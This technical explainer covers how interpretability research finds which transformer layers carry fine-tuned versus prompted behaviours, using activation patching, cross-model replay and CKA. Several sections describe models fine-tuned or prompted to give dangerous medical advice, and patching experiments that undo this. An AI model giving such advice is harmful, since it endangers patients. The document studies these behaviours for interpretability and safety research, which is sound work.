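# Where fine-tuned and prompted behaviours are located in the layers of a neural network

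## Layers, fine-tuning, prompts and what it means to locate a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by passing the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Developers have two main ways of changing its behaviour. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its weights, the learned numbers inside each layer. Or they can leave the weights alone and add instructions or examples to the prompt. Researchers trying to locate a behaviour ask which layers produce the new behaviour in each case, and whether they are the same layers.

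Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that already followed instructions, on a dataset of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the original. Someone could instead begin a conversation with the original model by telling it to give confident, dangerous medical advice. If the instruction works, a patient could get the same harmful sentence from either model, even though only the fine-tuned model's weights have changed.

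The base model here is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if, like this one, it has been through instruction training already. Write $M$ for some measure of the behaviour, such as the share of answers with harmful advice, $x$ for the patient's question and $s$ for the added prompt text. Then

$$\text{trained effect} = M(\text{fine-tuned}, x) - M(\text{base}, x)$$

$$\text{prompted effect} = M(\text{base}, s + x) - M(\text{base}, x)$$

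The trained effect compares two networks on one input. The prompted effect compares two inputs in one network.

### The forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds something to that vector. At any one token position,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ from its MLP block. Researchers call the running vector $h$ the residual stream, and each vector that a component adds to it a write. The attention write draws on the residual stream at this position and all earlier ones. The MLP block, a small two-step network, works on one position at a time and applies the same weights at each. Attention is therefore the only component that moves information between positions.

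*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), unrolls the equation to give the final vector as the token's starting vector plus every write along the way. (The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for a fixed input mostly reweights the contributions.) Each write depends on the writes below it, so removing what layer 5 adds also changes what layers 6 to 28 add. A layer's own contribution to a behaviour is therefore not the same as the effect of removing that layer.

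### How training and prompting enter the network

Full fine-tuning starts from the base weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where the change $\Delta\Phi$ has as many numbers in it as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that researchers now use for many of the experiments on this subject. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $A$ and $B$, so that an input $x$ to that matrix produces

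$$W_0x + BAx$$

The rank $r$, the inner dimension that $A$ and $B$ share, is small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full matrix had rank 12,288. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. For GPT-3, with $r = 4$ and only two kinds of attention matrix trained, the stored weights for a new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Loos and Eberle used rank 32 on all the linear modules of their models.

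LoRA is useful for locating a behaviour because it keeps the trained addition $BAx$ separate from the old output $W_0x$, so a researcher can switch the addition off one layer at a time. But the two are separate only within a single matrix. By layer 20, the input $x$ already includes the effects of the additions in layers 1 to 19, so even the frozen weights there give different outputs than before fine-tuning.

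A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation. Few-shot examples are questions with answers that demonstrate a task to the model. Both add tokens to the input, which the network processes with its existing weights, and those tokens can affect the answer only through attention. At every layer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one. It then uses the weighted sum of the values to compute what it adds to the residual stream.

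Keys and values for past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Loos and Eberle point out that in a standard transformer, earlier positions can influence later ones only through this cache. Some newer models are more complicated. For example, Qwen3.5-4B replaces 24 of its 32 attention layers with a variant that compresses the past into a state of fixed size.

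A known mechanism for copying patterns shows how a prompt's influence can involve more than one layer. In the text A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. In a small two-layer model, one head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. In the second layer, an "induction head" at the last B matches this information, attends to C and raises its probability. Barez and colleagues use this circuit as a running case study. The question of which layer holds the effect has no single right answer here, because the second-layer head finds C only by using what the first-layer head wrote.

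Fine-tuning and a system prompt can both make a model give bad medical advice, though they differ in which layers they affect directly. Changed weights act at every token position, but only in the layers that hold them. If a fine-tune alters only layers 10 to 12, then on the same text the residual stream below layer 10 is identical to the base model's, and the trained effect has to begin at layer 10 or above. A system prompt supplies keys and values at every layer, so the tokens of the patient's question can pick up the instruction in layer 1 and again in layers 15 and 27. Blocking attention to the prompt in one layer still lets those tokens attend to it in all the others.

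In practice, the contrast between fine-tuned and prompted behaviours is less clear. Many fine-tunes change every layer, so there is no lower bound on the layer where a trained behaviour can start. Changed weights also alter the keys and values of the prompt's tokens, so a trained effect, like a prompted one, may reach the answer through the key-value cache. One way to find out how much of the effect takes this route is to record activations from the fine-tuned model and replay them in its base model.

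### Four questions in "where is it stored?"

People who ask where a network stores a behaviour may want to know any of these things:

- Which weights changed? Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the answer. For a prompted effect it is "none". For a LoRA on every layer it is "some in every layer", which is correct and not much help.
- Which activations carry the effect? An activation is any vector that the network computes during a run, and a prompted effect has to travel through activations just as a trained one does.
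- Where can an intervention control the behaviour? A researcher might edit a weight matrix or add a vector to the residual stream, and some layers respond better than others.
- Where can a researcher read the behaviour out? A classifier may be able to tell from layer 12 that harmful advice is coming, several layers before the network produces any of it.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Comparing weights and reading out information require only observation, while finding what carries or controls an effect requires intervention. Activation patching is the standard intervention for finding what carries an effect.

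### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network twice, records an activation in one run, inserts it into the other and measures how the output changes. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models by treating single neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables for gender bias in GPT-2. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then used it to trace facts through layers and token positions.

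Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run they recorded the network's activations. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. In the restored run they kept the noise but put back one recorded activation. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output.

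Patching the residual stream at a layer tests something different from patching that layer's write, which is what the layer adds to the stream. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that layers 1 to 15 have added, so a large effect there means that the information has arrived by layer 15, perhaps from much lower down. Patching only layer 15's write tests what that layer contributes. If a researcher replaces the residual stream at every position, with the same weights in both runs, the layers above repeat the run that supplied the activations. The patch then recovers the full effect at any depth, so only a partial replacement can help locate a behaviour.

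To compare effects of different sizes, researchers divide by the whole difference between the runs. The recovery fraction is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}}$$

where "with" is the run that shows the behaviour, "without" is the run that lacks it, and "patched" is the second run after the insertion. For a fine-tune the denominator is the trained effect, and for a system prompt it is the prompted effect, so the two can share a scale. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use the same ratio for facts. In one of their examples the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised one. A patch that brought it back to 0.5 would have a recovery fraction of 0.54.

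The recovery fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports patches between a base and a fine-tuned version of the Apertus model, which scored 0.43 and −0.04 respectively on a test with textbook summaries. When the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states were inserted at the positions after the text, the base model's score fell to −0.48, giving a recovery fraction of about 1.9. A patched network is a hybrid that training never produced, so some of its behaviour may be an effect of the mixing. The fraction is also sensitive to small errors when its denominator, the trained effect, is small. With a trained effect of 7.2 percentage points, an error of one point in the patched rate changes the fraction by 0.14.

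Patching an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for instance, restoring the clean keys and values in the second layer's attention brought accuracy on a copying task with corrupted input back to the full clean-run level, so those keys and values were sufficient for the task.

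Necessity and sufficiency often go together, but not always. Loos and Eberle tested both by swapping key-value caches between base and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned cache was necessary for a trained habit of always answering in German, and it was also sufficient to produce that habit in the base model. For a trained habit of reasoning step by step in Llama-3.1-8B, the cache was sufficient but not necessary, because the changed weights could also produce the habit on their own during generation. For misalignment in Qwen, a cache covering all of the prompt except its last token was necessary but not sufficient. For converting English requests into formal parse trees, the cache was neither necessary nor sufficient in most of their tests.

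In these experiments, "sufficient" means sufficient given the rest of the receiving network. If a patch makes the base model give bad medical advice, the base model's later layers have still turned the patched activation into sentences about dosages. Redundancy can make tests of necessity misleading. If two routes each carry the effect, removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit identified this way typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

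### Control, read-out and similarity

Finding the layer that carries a behaviour does not necessarily show which layer to edit to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. For each fact, they measured the recovery fraction at a layer, then tried to overwrite the fact by editing the MLP weights there with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues had built on their tracing results. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, the correlation between recovery fraction and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and edits succeeded almost perfectly even for facts that tracing had placed in other layers.

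This is strong evidence against inferring one kind of location from the other, but it concerns facts and weight edits and may not apply to every behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found contrary evidence using function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on few-shot examples of a task and then add to a run without examples to make the model perform the task. The layers where patching recovered most overlapped substantially with the layers where adding the vector worked best, for example layers 12 to 18 in the base version of Llama. This overlap is based on the cases where patching had an effect, and in the base version of Gemma-2 the median patch recovered nothing. Researchers probably need to measure for each behaviour whether the layers that carry it are also the layers that control it.

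Reading information out of a layer is easier than intervening on it, but proves less. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. Vig and colleagues object that probes show only correlation, because a layer may coincidentally contain information that the rest of the network never uses. A layer can also be a good place to control a behaviour even when the behaviour is hard to detect there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports function vectors that steer a model successfully although the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to get a token prediction, does not decode the answer.

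Another observational tool, centered kernel alignment or CKA, scores how similar two sets of activations are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers and networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, with each column shifted to have mean zero. In its linear form,

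$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. Someone studying the medical fine-tune could compute it between base and fine-tuned model at each layer and look for the depth at which the two part ways.

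A dip in that curve would be a reason to try patching there, but it would not yet show cause. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which moving the activations of a single input reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, while the classes in the data stayed just as separable. The same researchers could also set the CKA scores of several layers to values chosen in advance while hardly changing what the network did.

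High scores can also be misleading. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1, even for random and unrelated data, as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs. A residual stream several thousand numbers wide, compared on a few hundred prompts, has far more features than inputs and is therefore subject to this bias. A debiased version of CKA corrects it.

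## Replaying recorded activations from a fine-tuned model in its base model

Meng and colleagues patched activations between runs of one model on different inputs. Replay keeps the input the same and changes the model. For a single component, the procedure is:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same tokens and measure the behaviour in each. The difference is the trained effect.
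2. During the fine-tuned run, record the component's output, for example what one attention head writes at the last token.
3. Run the base model on the same tokens again. At that component, discard the output and insert the recorded one.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual, with the base model's weights, from the altered residual stream.
5. Measure the behaviour and divide the change by the trained effect. The result is the recovery fraction.

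Step 3 makes sense only if both models process the same tokens, but if each model generated its own answer, the answers would soon differ. Researchers often avoid this problem with teacher forcing, in which they feed both models the same fixed answer and measure the probability each model assigns to each successive token.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this procedure in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* as cross-model activation patching, which is the term to search for. "Replay" is only a description here, and other papers use the word differently. Xing, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay*, adjust a fine-tuned model's input until its internal predictions resemble the base model's. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), replay means giving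 one model's written reasoning to another. The closest use is in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which studies a network that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Replaying the expert choices of a version with a trained prompt in the plain model closed at most 3.4% of the performance gap between them.

### A three-layer example

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1 and passes through three layers. In the base model, layers 1 and 2 add nothing and layer 3 adds half of what it receives, so the output is 1.5. Fine-tuning changes only layer 2's weights, so that it adds 1. Layer 3 now receives 2 and adds 1, which raises the output to 3, so the trained effect is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

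| Intervention in the base model | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0% |
| Replay layer 2's write, let layer 3 recompute | 3 | 100% |
| Replay layer 3's write | 2 | 33% |
| Replay layer 2's write, hold layer 3 at its base write | 2.5 | 67% |
| Replace the whole state after layer 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Replay layer 2's write and add layer 3's recorded difference | 3.5 | 133% |

Replaying the two writes separately recovers 100% and 33%. The total exceeds 100% because the same 0.5 is counted twice. Replaying layer 2's write makes layer 3 add 0.5 more than before, and this counts towards layer 2. Replaying layer 3's write by itself counts the same 0.5 towards layer 3.

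The 100% is layer 2's total effect, which includes everything that later layers do in response. To get its direct effect, the researcher keeps the later layers' writes at their base values, which leaves 67%. Nothing comes after layer 3, so its total and direct effects are both 33%, and the direct effects sum to 100%. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, note that causal inference has the same distinction, between total and controlled direct effects. In a real transformer, the direct effects sum exactly only in the final residual vector, because the normalisation and conversion to probabilities that follow are nonlinear.

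A researcher can use the total effect to measure the full result of the change in layer 2, or direct effects to divide the output among the layers that wrote it. Layer 3 gets 33% under both measures, even though fine-tuning did not change its weights. Replay identifies the components that carry a trained effect, whether or not training changed them. Weight grafting, which copies weights rather than activations, would attribute none of the effect to layer 3.

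### Replacing a state, replacing a write, adding a difference

The last two rows of the table show why it matters exactly what goes into the base model. Replacing the whole state after layer 3 recovers 100%, three times as much as replacing layer 3's write, because the state also contains what layer 2 added. (Doing this at every token is the same as stitching the fine-tuned model's early layers to the base model's late ones.)

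A researcher can also record the difference between the two models' writes and add it to the base model's write. For one component on one input, this gives the same result as replacing the write, but with several components the results may differ. Once layer 2's write has been changed, layer 3 already writes the extra 0.5, so adding its recorded difference of 0.5 raises the output to 3.5, whereas replacing both writes would give 3.

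The two methods also differ when researchers average the activation difference over many inputs into one fixed vector, which loses whatever varied between inputs. Such a vector can still be informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes AI agents that used activation differences to work out what a model's narrow fine-tuning had been about. But being able to read this information from a vector gives little evidence of how much of the behaviour the vector would reproduce.

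*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports replays at layer 18 that replaced only part of the base model's state, along selected directions. Inserting the fine-tuned model's coordinates in a plane of Fourier components raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Inserting them along the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions were enough to reach 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The fraction of the gain recovered is somewhat lower, because that percentage is a share of the fine-tuned model's full score.

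### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues studied why training a model on arithmetic makes it better at tracking which object is in which box. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gives the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it, both reach 82%.

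Prakash and colleagues traced the task to 72 attention heads in the base model, which fall into four groups. "Structure readers" collect information about each box's part of the sentence, "position detectors" use it to find where in the list the answer is, and "position transmitters" carry that position to the last token, where "value fetchers" attend to the object at that position and copy it. The same 72 heads also account for most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. When the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with their averages, Goat-7B still scored 73% and FLoat-7B 72%.

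They then replayed each group's outputs, recorded from the fine-tuned models, in Llama-7B. Replaying the value fetchers' outputs alone raised its accuracy to the full fine-tuned level, and replaying the position transmitters' outputs also gave a substantial gain. The replay could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed the format of the activations so much that the base model could no longer use them.

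The value fetchers come last in the chain, so their recorded outputs already include any improvement in the heads that feed them. Their measured effect therefore doesn't establish that arithmetic training improved the fetchers themselves. The measured effects are total effects, and those of the transmitters and the fetchers overlap for the same reason as those of layers 2 and 3 in the example. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from both extra heads that joined the circuit during fine-tuning and better encoding in the heads that both models share. Replaying the transmitters' recorded outputs while holding the fetchers at their base outputs would show how much of the transmitters' effect depends on the fetchers.

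### Asiaee's operator and its theory

Prakash and colleagues replayed heads from a circuit they had already mapped. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, dropped that requirement and searched all the attention heads and MLP blocks of a model for those that carry the effect of full fine-tuning. For a set $S$ of components, the patched model is

$$P_S(x) = f_{\text{base}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(A_S := a_S^{\text{ft}}(x))}(x)$$

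The "do" means that the researcher sets the outputs $A_S$ of those components to the values $a_S^{\text{ft}}(x)$ recorded in the fine-tuned model on the same input, and the base model recomputes everything else. Asiaee measures recovery with a score $\psi$, averaged over inputs, that is higher for better answers, and calls the trained effect on this score the lift.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the components in some set $T$. Replaying all of $T$ reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly on every input. The proof goes through the network from bottom to top. A component in $T$ has the right output because the researcher inserted it. A component outside $T$ has the same weights as its counterpart in the fine-tuned model and receives the same inputs, so it produces the same output. In the three-layer example, $T$ is layer 2. Full fine-tuning changes every component, so the result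 does not guarantee that replaying a small set is enough.

For that case Asiaee uses a first-order expansion. Let $\Delta_m$ be the recorded difference in component $m$'s output. On any one input,

$$\psi(P_S) - \psi(f_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{m \in S} \langle g_{m,S}, \Delta_m \rangle + R_S$$

where $g_{m,S}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $m$'s output while the other components in $S$ stay fixed. The remainder satisfies

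$$|R_S| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_t \lVert H_S(t) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_S \rVert^2$$

where $H_S(t)$ holds the second derivatives of the score at a fraction $t$ of the way from the base outputs to the fine-tuned ones. The approximation is therefore good when the score is nearly linear over the change that training made.

The gradient has $S$ in its subscript because a component's influence depends on what else the researcher patches. In the three-layer example, layer 2 has a gradient of 1.5 when patched alone, since layer 3 amplifies its output. With layer 3 patched too, the gradient is 1. The single-component terms add up to 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2, which is 133% of the trained effect, while the joint terms add up to the correct 1.5. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores only to rank candidates, then patches the top-ranked set together and measures how much of the effect this recovers.

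### A test with planted mediators

Asiaee tested whether patching finds the right components by building small transformers in which those components were known. Each had 16 attention heads in four layers and learned to read a label from three positions in a sequence. Asiaee then moved the label to three other positions and retrained only three chosen heads to find it there, so a good method should pick out those three heads.

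Ranking heads by how much their activations changed is an obvious alternative to patching that takes less compute. In a harder version of the test, Asiaee made this ranking misleading by copying the retrained heads into three decoys, whose activations also changed a lot but had only a twentieth of the effect on the output. The table gives the Jaccard overlap with the true set (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), averaged over five training runs.

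| Method | Only the three heads changed | Noise added to other heads | Decoys added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy patching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Single-component patching | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Size of activation change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Without decoys, ranking heads by the size of the activation change found the right ones every time and beat patching. With decoys, greedy patching, which adds the most helpful head at each step and rescores the set, did clearly better. Single-component patching beat ranking by size by 0.16 in the decoy test, but this lead is about as large as the standard errors of the two figures and could easily be chance. That result matters most for what follows, because Asiaee used single-component patching on language models. Even with the right heads, the best three-head patch in the first version of the test recovered only 71% of the lift, because part of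 what training had changed in those heads lay after the point where Asiaee inserted the activations.

### Five of 408 components in Pythia

The main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 408 components. Asiaee fine-tuned all the model's weights on 1,024 examples from each of three question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems with worked solutions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical yes/no/maybe questions). Asiaee ranked the components on 500 examples, then replayed the top few together on 500 others. Replaying all 408 recovered 99.7% to 101.3% of the lift, so the parts left out, such as the embeddings, contribute little to it.

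| Question set | Recovery with 3, 5 and 16 components | Share of the lift from the end token | Accuracy, base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22%, 34%, 69% | 6% | 2.0% → 3.5% |
| MMLU | 74%, 93%, 98% | 89% | 22.7% → 23.9% |
| PubMedQA | 92%, 103%, 102% | 62% | 40.4% → 54.1% |

On MMLU and PubMedQA, replaying the activations of five of the 408 components recovers nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning. A larger model, Pythia-1.4B, gave a similar result in a single training run on PubMedQA, where five components, all MLP blocks, recovered 94% of the improvement. In that run, five components chosen at random recovered 4%, and the five with the largest activation changes made the score much worse than the base model's (−71%).

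On MMLU, these components mostly carry a learned tendency to stop after the answer letter. The score is the average log-probability of the reference answer under teacher forcing, and each MMLU reference answer has two tokens, a letter and an end-of-sequence token that marks where generation stops. Learning to predict the end token accounts for 89% of the lift. The fine-tuned model predicted the letter no better than a predictor that ignores the question and gives each letter its overall frequency. Its accuracy stayed around 25%, the level expected from guessing.

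The PubMedQA result is weaker than it looks, because the fine-tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. Its accuracy of 54.1% is the same as always answering "yes" would give. The trained effect that the experiment locates consists of answering in the right format, stopping, and preferring the most common label. The result does not show that five components hold biomedical knowledge.

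GSM8K is the more interesting case because its targets average 98 tokens and the end token contributes only 6% of the lift. Its effect is also the least concentrated, with 16 components leaving almost a third of it unexplained. Three question sets are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit the idea that a simple habit can pass through a few components while a change in how the model writes out solutions passes through many.

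The ranking of components is only partly stable across training runs. When Asiaee retrained the model with a different random seed and different examples, the new ranking of all components correlated with the old one at 0.96 on GSM8K, but at only 0.62 on PubMedQA and 0.44 on MMLU. The top eight on MMLU hardly overlapped between runs (Jaccard 0.21). To save time, Asiaee scored the components in groups, holding the rest of each group at base outputs, so some scores missed effects that pass through later members of the group. Recomputing exact total effects changed the order of the MLP blocks but not the main finding. The top five then recovered 42% on GSM8K, 97% on MMLU and 98% on PubMedQA.

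### Adapters placed by patching score

If five components carry the effect, it might seem sensible to train only the layers that contain them. Asiaee gives a condition under which this would work. Let $\delta$ be the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the fine-tuned model, and $\varepsilon$ the average distance between the outputs of a locally trained model and those of the patched model. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of output, then

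$$\text{loss}_{\text{local}} \le \text{loss}_{\text{ft}} + L(\delta + \varepsilon)$$

Good localisation makes $\delta$ small but does not reduce $\varepsilon$, which depends on whether a few trainable weights can produce the activations that the researcher inserted directly.

To test this, Asiaee trained 405 LoRA adapters on Pythia-410M. Some covered the layers with the highest-scoring attention heads, others covered random layers or layers picked by one of two other rules, and others covered all 24 layers at a lower rank. The adapters in each comparison had exactly the same number of trainable parameters.

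Using patching scores to choose which layers get adapters did not reliably improve results. On GSM8K, this method gave the worst average test loss of the five, 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for all layers. On MMLU and PubMedQA it gave the lowest average loss, but by less than the variation between training runs. It also showed no clear advantage over random placement when only one to three layers had adapters, where placement ought to matter most.

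The test was not ideal for the patching method. Asiaee chose layers by the scores of their attention heads, although MLP blocks had ranked highest, and the adapters covered whole layers, although the ranking was of single components. Adapters that matched the ranking more closely might do better. For now, the result agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for editing facts, which is that researchers cannot tell where to change the weights from knowing which component carries an effect.

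### Seventeen heads and bad medical advice

Researchers can also replay activations from the base model in the fine-tuned model, to test whether the activations they replace are necessary for the fine-tuned behaviour. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher did this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks), screened the 200 whose weights had changed most in fine-tuning, and added units one at a time as long as they made safe answers more likely without hurting performance on school science questions. The search stopped at 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

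With those 17 heads replaced, the fine-tuned model's safe answers to 36 new medical questions rose from 3 to 27, and its unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1. The base model gave 30 safe answers. Without patching, including three examples of safe answers in the prompt produced 23 safe answers and 9 unsafe ones.

The heads that most affected behaviour were not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. Across units, the rank correlation between weight change and effect on behaviour was slightly negative (−0.17). One would expect this if many of these heads, like layer 3 in the example, pass on a change that came from elsewhere.

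The experiment never replayed the 17 heads' activations from the fine-tuned model in the base model. It ran a weaker test, adding one averaged difference vector at layer 15, so it does not quite support the researcher's conclusion that copying activations can make the fine-tuned model safe but cannot make the base model unsafe. Measured by a multiple-choice score, the vector reduced the base model's preference for safe answers from +25.1 to −0.2, while a random vector of the same size left it at +19.9. The effect was smaller in written answers to 15 questions, where the real vector reduced the number of safe answers from 14 to 9 and the random vector reduced it to 12. Only two answers became unsafe with the real vector and one with the random vector. These results do not establish whether the 17 heads are sufficient to produce bad medical advice.

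These results all come from one training run per model, and another language model judged the answers. When the experiment was repeated on Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the researcher loosened a setting that limits side effects.

### Preference training in Llama-3.2-1B

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) replayed whole hidden states, one layer at a time, between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The inputs were 80 pairs of answers in which human raters had preferred one to the other, and the measure was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Replaying tuned states in the base model raised this difference most in the middle of the 16-layer network, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised there, mainly at layer 8.

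The conclusion does not follow, since a whole state at layer 8 contains the output of all the layers before it. The weak effect that Chaudhury reports for late layers is also puzzling. If the swap covers every token, replacing the state after the last layer should reproduce almost the entire trained effect, because only the final normalisation and output step remain. A peak in the middle would then mean that the patched model shows a stronger effect than the tuned model, which might reflect the mixing of two models more than the location of alignment.

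There are other reasons to treat Chaudhury's results with caution. In a regression predicting the patching effect from how far each layer's activations had moved, only layer 8 received a non-zero weight. That weight was negative (−0.18), so a larger change at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. Chaudhury also reports that four principal components of the tuned activations reproduce nearly the full effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. The study is a reasonable first attempt, but one pair of small models is not enough to support a claim about alignment in general.

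### States that the base model never reaches

A common objection to patching is that it can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes that the set of natural states could have, swapping single coordinates between states must eventually produce a state outside the set. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another will usually give a point off the circle. The paper also found divergent states with three widely used intervention methods on real networks.

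Replay is particularly open to this objection because training may have moved the fine-tuned model's activations outside the base model's usual range. Xing and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they inserted base activations directly into models trained by reinforcement learning. Some scores improved, but the two sets of representations did not line up well, so the researchers adjusted the input instead.

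An unusual state could produce the right behaviour by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs and that the fine-tuned model does not use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute in which one group showed that patching part of a state can succeed through a dormant pathway, and another questioned how often this happens in practice.

Researchers can at least measure how unusual an inserted activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's normal activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the inserted activation $a$:

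$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

The default rule flags activations with $D > 2$ and labels them harmful if they also have a sizeable effect on the output. This rule is a poor fit for replay because an activation that carries newly trained behaviour should both be unusual for the base model and have a sizeable effect on its output. The rule would therefore flag these activations along with artefacts.

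Intervening at another token position is a more convincing control. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at one position changed a model's expressed confidence. Interventions at the next position disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect, so the disturbance alone could not explain the result. Patching experiments between two models could use the same control, along with random components or random vectors of matched size.

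The objection has more force against replays that make a model's answers worse than against replays that restore a specific and demanding behaviour. Almost any damage to a network can make its answers worse, as the random vector did in the medical experiment, but it is much harder to see how damage could make a model give sound medical advice on 27 questions out of 36. Even so, a replay that restores such a behaviour could work through an unusual route.

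### Effects that do not combine

The effects of replaying single components are also a poor guide to the effect of replaying them together. In Asiaee's GSM8K experiment, replaying all the attention heads recovered 74% of the lift, while replaying all the MLP blocks made the model far worse than the base model, at −161%. Replaying both recovered 100%. On PubMedQA, heads alone and MLP blocks alone each recovered 103%, and replaying both gave a result within a few points of that. Adding the separate results would predict about −87% for GSM8K and 207% for PubMedQA.

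Part of the discrepancy is the double counting from the three-layer example, since the heads could respond to patched MLP blocks and the other way round. The rest is interaction, meaning that one component's output has a different effect depending on the other's. Kadu and colleagues propose a way to isolate it. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the measured score when the researcher forces component A to output $u$ and a later component B to output $v$, and let 0 stand for a component's normal output. The contrast

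$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Ordinary patching supplies only the last two terms. Patching A alone does not supply $Y(u,0)$, because B then recomputes instead of staying at its normal output.

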